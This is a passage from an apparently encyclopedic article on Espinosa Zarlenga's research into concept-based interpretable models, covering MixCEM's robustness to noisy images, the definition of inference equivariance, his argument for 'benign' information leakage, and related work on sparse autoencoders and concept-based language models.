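Without corrections, every model does poorly on noisy images, and MixCEM's 17.3% accuracy on the birds would be useless in practice. Its advantage appears once someone corrects it. With a fifth of the groups corrected, it identifies 62.2% of the birds in noisy images, nearly twice the CEM's share. The biggest improvement came on a task with 50 kinds of animal and labels for only a tenth of the 85 concepts, where MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images after corrections was up to about 48 points above the CEM's and 41 above IntCEM's.

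ProbCBM matched MixCEM on noisy celebrity photographs once all six concepts were right. Much of the resistance to noise therefore probably comes from having fixed vectors. But ProbCBM does poorly when the concepts are incomplete. On clean images in the animal task, it scored 67.1% without corrections, while MixCEM scored 88.7%. MixCEM's contribution is to combine resistance to noise with good accuracy when the concepts are incomplete.

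Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wrote that MixCEM responded best overall to corrections on every task, clean or noisy, but their detailed results don't quite support this. IntCEM did slightly better on clean celebrity photographs. It also did better on clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, where an automatic method had supplied the concepts. On noisy CIFAR-10 images the ordinary CBM did best, averaging 71.3% across the different numbers of corrections, against 68.5% for MixCEM.

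The team also proposed a minimum standard called *bounded intervenability*. After an expert has corrected some concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone. Otherwise, the user would do better to ignore the image. The team estimated this minimum with a separate network that saw only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met it on noisy images, and no other model designed for incomplete concepts did so as consistently. MixCEM fell short on CIFAR-10, and on the celebrity images when the expert corrected between 40% and 80% of the concepts. The team blamed unreliable concept labels in both datasets.

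MixCEM's advantage under correction also held for blurred, shrunken and distorted images, as well as noisy ones, and for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits in colour photographs. In another test, backgrounds matched the species in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. MixCEM beat IntCEM there by more than ten points with incomplete concepts after all corrections. Several simpler models, including the ordinary CBM, did better than MixCEM when the concepts were complete and no corrections were made.

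On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was only 1.1 to 1.5 points less accurate than the CEM on three of the six tasks, and its concept predictions were usually slightly worse. It has more parameters and more settings to choose than a CEM, and it averages 50 randomly varied predictions for each answer. But it trains faster than IntCEM because it doesn't simulate series of corrections.

Two problems remain. An expert can't correct a concept that noise has made unrecognisable, and some poisoning may still occur. When the labelled concepts are incomplete, corrections don't always restore accuracy on noisy images to its level on clean ones. On the animal task, with every labelled concept corrected, MixCEM reached 98.5% accuracy on clean images but 83.7% on noisy ones. Some of the information that the labels miss is lost along with the noise.

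In a side experiment, the team removed the penalty for wrong concept predictions. MixCEM still improved strongly with corrections, because the training of its fixed vectors already used the true labels. However, its own concept predictions became less accurate when the penalty was too small. A model that responds well to corrections can therefore use the right concepts when someone supplies them, but the concepts it predicts on its own may still be a poor explanation.

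### Co-authored papers

Several of his other papers from these years deal with imperfect experts and labels, which the simulated tests leave out. According to dblp, he worked with Katherine Collins and others on human uncertainty about concepts (2023), with Emiliano Penaloza and others on using preference optimisation to handle mislabelled concepts (2025), and with Andrea Pugnana and others on models that learn when to defer to experts who may be wrong (2025). With Naveen Raman and others, he studied whether CBMs predict each concept from the relevant part of the input, a property called locality. Margeloiu and colleagues had raised a similar question in 2021. His neural-symbolic paper with Barbiero and others (2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* explains that this model builds a logical rule from the concept vectors, then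 applies it to the concepts' degrees of truth. He was also first author of *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, written with Shams, Jamnik, Swami Sankaranarayanan, Jerone Andrews and Alice Xiang and presented in 2024 at ECCV, a computer vision conference.

### Teaching and service

Espinosa Zarlenga taught discrete mathematics at Cambridge from 2021. In early 2023 he also taught explainable AI in a master's course on advanced topics in machine learning, according to his University of Cambridge page. For 2023–24 he offered master's students two projects that continued his own research.

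The first, which he planned to supervise with Jamnik and Shams, was about choosing which concepts to have an expert correct when corrections are limited. Existing policies pick whichever concept looks best at the moment. He suggested using reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, to plan several questions ahead and account for how much each one demands of the expert, since real experts "don't have infinite patience, certainty, and time".

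The second project, with Jamnik, started from the idea that a CEM's vectors may contain concepts nobody has labelled. A student would look for these concepts, for example by grouping similar vectors, ask an expert to name them, and retrain the model with the new concepts on its list. If this worked for the raven and the crow, "large" could change from a hidden signal to a named concept that a birdwatcher can see and correct.

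He also helped organise a workshop on human-interpretable AI, held alongside the data-mining conference KDD in Barcelona on 26 August 2024. He edited its proceedings with seven colleagues, including Gabriele Ciravegna, Barbiero, Shams, Giannini and Jamnik. He wrote one of the workshop papers with Evan Rex, Andrei Margeloiu and Jamnik. It extended the idea of corrections from concepts to a model's input features, so that a person could supply missing values while the model was in use.

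## Oxford, mid-2025 to 2026: present role and the case for information leakage

In the summer of 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga was still a final-year PhD student at Cambridge, according to *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, his and Barbiero's slides for a summer school on neurosymbolic AI (Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2025). By the 2026 AAAI conference, where the two gave a tutorial, he had become a Junior Research Fellow at Oxford. Trinity College Oxford's *Trinity People* lists him as a fellow in computer science.

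The exact dates are less clear. Gates Cambridge lists him as an alumnus but gives no thesis title or completion date. Trinity College Oxford's *Junior Research Fellowship in Mathematics or Computer Science* (2024) advertised a three-year post starting on 1 October 2025, which fits the timing of his move but doesn't show who was appointed.

### A definition of interpretability

In August 2025, he and Barbiero published a paper with the same title as the slides, written with Alberto Termine, Jamnik and Marra. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complained that existing definitions of interpretability don't tell an engineer what to build. Their own definition compares two routes to an answer. Suppose a model decides whether a pictured digit is even. On one route, the model computes its answer and a person translates it into words. On the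 other, the person translates the model's inputs into words, such as "not red" and "not a one", and then works out the answer unaided. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes always lead to the same answer:

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*

Here *m* is the model, *h* is the person's own reasoning and *τ* is the translation. The paper calls this property *inference equivariance*.

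Checking it on every possible input is infeasible, because even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. That is about 10³⁰, far below the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although the paper mistakenly says it is higher. Concepts make checking manageable, since ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. But this works only if the translation keeps each concept's meaning, and if the rest of the input adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known. The second condition is hard to reconcile with information leakage.

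In the 2026 tutorial, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga also gave practical reasons for wanting interpretable models: a wrongful arrest based on face recognition, a hiring tool that discriminated against women, and the EU AI Act, which gives people affected by some decisions of high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". They listed leakage among the open questions, saying it was still unclear how it affects interpretability and how to remove it entirely. In a paper of his own for that year's ICML conference in Seoul, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that removing leakage entirely was the wrong goal.

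### The view he opposes

Espinosa Zarlenga wrote against the common view that leakage is simply a defect. He counted his own 2023 paper on impurity among the works that hold this view, and he sorted the case against leakage into three claims:

- *Corrections become unreliable*, because changing a concept may also change information hidden in it.
- *The model becomes uninterpretable*, because its answer no longer rests only on concepts that a person can read.
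- *The model becomes unsafe*, because the hidden information may reflect an accidental pattern or mislead the model on unfamiliar inputs. His 2025 work on leakage poisoning is part of the evidence here.

In the tutorial, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga described two models that other researchers designed to prevent leakage. GlanceNets are designed to keep the known concepts separate from everything else in the image. Autoregressive CBMs predict concepts one after another, so they can represent the links between concepts explicitly and are less likely to encode them in the scores.

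His reply starts from concept incompleteness, which he thinks is normal outside benchmarks. When he withheld more and more concept labels from the bird dataset, the concept bottleneck models (CBMs) that allow little leakage lost the most accuracy. He also cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. He argues that finding concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, because models built that way still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

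### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation *Ĉ*ᵢ splits into a part *C̄*ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual *R*ᵢ that it doesn't.

*Sufficiency* means that the residuals together, *R*, contain everything the image *X* reveals about the answer *Y* that the true concepts *C* miss:

I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

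If nobody has labelled size, the residuals have to contain it.

*Localization* means that the correctable part of a concept adds about as much information about the answer as the true label would:

I(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

The subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*. If the residual also recorded that the beak is black, a birdwatcher who confirmed the black beak would give the label predictor no new information, and the condition would fail.

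A model can meet both conditions and still ignore corrections, because its label predictor may not use the parts that can be corrected. He therefore considers benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model to be accurate and respond to corrections when the concepts are incomplete.

To encourage this kind of leakage, he adds a term to the training objective. It is the error on the answer when every concept has its true value:

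*L*_int = average of *L*_y( *f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y* )

In each training step, the program sets all the labelled concepts to their true values, runs the label predictor again and penalises a wrong answer. MixCEM's training included a similar penalty, but this penalty works with any CBM, and it made a concept embedding model (CEM) only about 10% slower to train. An engineer chooses how much weight to give it. Independent training, in which the label predictor is trained only on true concepts, is the extreme case.

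The paper includes a proof that minimising this term achieves sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the true concepts and the residuals are known:

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* | *C*)

Training can't change *H*(*Y* | *C*), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the error only by putting more useful information into the residuals.

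The proof assumes that a fully corrected bottleneck separates into the true concepts and a residual, so it can't show that training produces this separation. Sufficiency doesn't guarantee the separation either, since a residual that copied the whole photograph would be sufficient.

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When a correction already supplies the beak's colour, the simplest solution is to use that value and leave the rest of the network's capacity for other things. He tested this on an ordinary network, with no penalty for wrong concept predictions. He matched 22 of its internal neurons to concepts and set them to the true values when computing the new term. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons' own activity came to follow the concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of about 81%. ROC-AUC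 is the chance that a bird with an attribute scores higher than a bird without it, so guessing gives 50%. The result supports the hypothesis, although models trained directly on the concept labels reached about 94%.

### The test on birds

For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. Under these conditions, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections, including a CEM trained without random corrections and a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled neurons beside its 22 concepts. They responded well once he added the new term.

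He then compared the improved hybrid with an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little. The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, against 47.61% for the independent CBM. It predicted the concepts almost equally well, with a ROC-AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. It also did better overall across a series of corrections.

He also checked whether the non-leaky model and the improved hybrid used the concepts in the same way. For each species, he compared the five neurons with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. He suggests that if the non-leaky model counts as interpretable, the improved hybrid should too.

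By his own accuracy figures, the two models predict the 22 concepts about equally well, but the hybrid correctly classifies roughly 26 more birds in every hundred. Most of that gain must come from information outside the concepts. Comparing the top five weights can't show how much the other 517 neurons contribute together. The unlabelled neurons can also take any value, so one with a small weight may still have a large effect.

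The results on corrections are stronger. In 2025, Parisini, Banerji and colleagues found that measures of leakage strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects it. Espinosa Zarlenga's tests don't rule out this pattern, but they show that a very leaky model can respond well to corrections if its training prepares it for them.

He found the same pattern on four more tasks. One had 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 photographs of each. For that task, he also tried randomly switching off 75% of the hybrid's unlabelled neurons during training to stop them memorising photographs. Another task involved animals, with labels for 9 of 85 concepts. The new term made an ordinary joint CBM more accurate than the non-leaky model before any corrections, but correcting its concepts then lowered its accuracy. Corrections overwrite a joint CBM's leaked information, so the old objection still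 holds for this design. The new term works best in models that protect the leaked information from corrections.

### Interpretability and safety

According to Espinosa Zarlenga, most claims that leakage makes a model less interpretable are unfalsifiable, because those who make them have no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. He therefore relied on the field's usual substitutes, such as concept accuracy and how a model responds to corrections.

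Yet the year before, he had helped propose a definition that gives the complaint a clear meaning. A birdwatcher who knows the weights of a non-leaky model can work out its answer from its list of concept scores, but the hybrid can give different answers for two birds with identical lists.

He responds that this problem affects every model with incomplete concepts, since even a non-leaky one can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong. An incomplete list of concepts may not distinguish ravens from crows, so a non-leaky model may call every raven a crow, but the list fully explains why the model does so.

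His better argument is that partial explanations are still useful. The hybrid offers much the same concepts as the non-leaky model, with far better accuracy, and an expert can still correct it. The 2025 definition also allows for degrees of interpretability. Whether greater accuracy is worth a less complete explanation depends on the use. It might be for a doctor who wants the right diagnosis and some of the reasons, but perhaps not for one who must justify a decision in full.

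*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), another paper Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, sets out a general theory of interpretability that is stricter about leakage. Barbiero was the primary author, and Espinosa Zarlenga contributed to the technical discussions and the writing. One of the theory's premises is that a model's output should depend only on concepts it shares with the user. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background shouldn't change the answer. A model with benign leakage breaks this rule by design. But the theory also covers models that combine an interpretable part with a residual, so the two positions may be closer than they look.

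He doesn't dispute that leakage can be unsafe. He accepts that models may learn *shortcuts*, or accidental patterns that predict the answer, but says this is a problem for neural networks in general and that researchers should study it separately. Still, his new term could make the problem worse, because it rewards any information that helps predict the answer in the training data. If most of the ravens in the training photographs stand on snow, the snow is as useful as the bird's size. His 2023 paper found that concept scores can hide such reliance on the background. Leakage that is benign on familiar photographs may therefore be harmful on unfamiliar ones. His 2025 work also found that leaked information can defeat corrections on noisy images, and the new paper has no tests on such images.

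### Sparse autoencoders and hidden concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga points out that many researchers who study language models already work with leakage. They use *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. They hope that each feature responds to a single concept, so that turning it up or down steers the model's behaviour. He sees localization as a formal version of this hope, and steering as a use of benign leakage. In his account, these researchers accept that a model will always use information beyond these concepts, and they try to locate each concept rather than purify it.

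The comparison is an analogy, since he ran no experiments on language models. An important difference is that the designer of a CBM chooses the concepts and trains the model with their labels, while a sparse autoencoder extracts features from an existing model, and those features may not match any human concept.

Sparse autoencoders can also turn hidden information into concepts that people can see. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, used them to look for finer concepts inside a CEM's vectors. The idea resembles a project that Espinosa Zarlenga had offered to Cambridge master's students in 2023–24. It works as follows:

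1. Train a CEM on broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables" for a picture of a kitchen.
2. Collect the vectors for that concept, and separate the pictures where the model thinks there are vegetables from those where it thinks there are none.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each feature it finds becomes a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions".
4. Show an expert the pictures that activate a feature most strongly, so that the expert can name it.
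5. Use the features as labels to train a new model, a hierarchical CEM.

In the new model, the active vector for "contains vegetables" is a mixture of the vectors for its sub-concepts. The model estimates the probability of the broad concept as

*p* = ½ (*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻)

where *p*⁺ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that implies vegetables and *p*⁻ is that of the likeliest one that implies their absence. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the model puts the chance of vegetables at 0.85.

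Hill and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including one they made from computer-generated kitchens, and ran a user study. They reported that people could understand the discovered sub-concepts and that correcting concepts at different levels improved accuracy. The method reduces the need for detailed labels, but its set of concepts can still be incomplete. The design assumes that vegetables are present only if one of the known sub-concepts is, so if the method had never discovered leeks, it might miss the vegetables in a kitchen containing only leeks.

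### Concept vectors in other researchers' models

Other researchers have also developed the idea of concept vectors, and Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga discussed two examples in the tutorial. Probabilistic CBMs give each concept a spread of possible vectors, which lets the model estimate its uncertainty. Energy-based CBMs use the vectors to calculate how likely one concept is when others are known.

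Concept-based language models are at an earlier stage. The tutorial left open whether a concept should belong to a single token (a word or part of a word), a sentence or a whole text, and what would count as a concept in fields such as genomics or law. Barbiero and colleagues reported that language models built on the theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model* matched equivalent opaque ones, a sign that the approach can scale.

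A larger example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Barbiero (2026) called it the largest publicly available language model that was interpretable by design in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*. For each token, Steerling scores a set of labelled concepts and a set of unlabelled ones, and keeps the highest scores in each set. It multiplies each concept's vector by its score and adds the results. A residual carries any information the concepts miss.

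This is similar to a CEM, although Steerling has one fixed vector per concept and a CEM computes two for each concept from the input. Barbiero drew both designs in the same notation but didn't say that one came from the other, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence. In Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, information can leak through both Steerling's unlabelled concepts and its residual.
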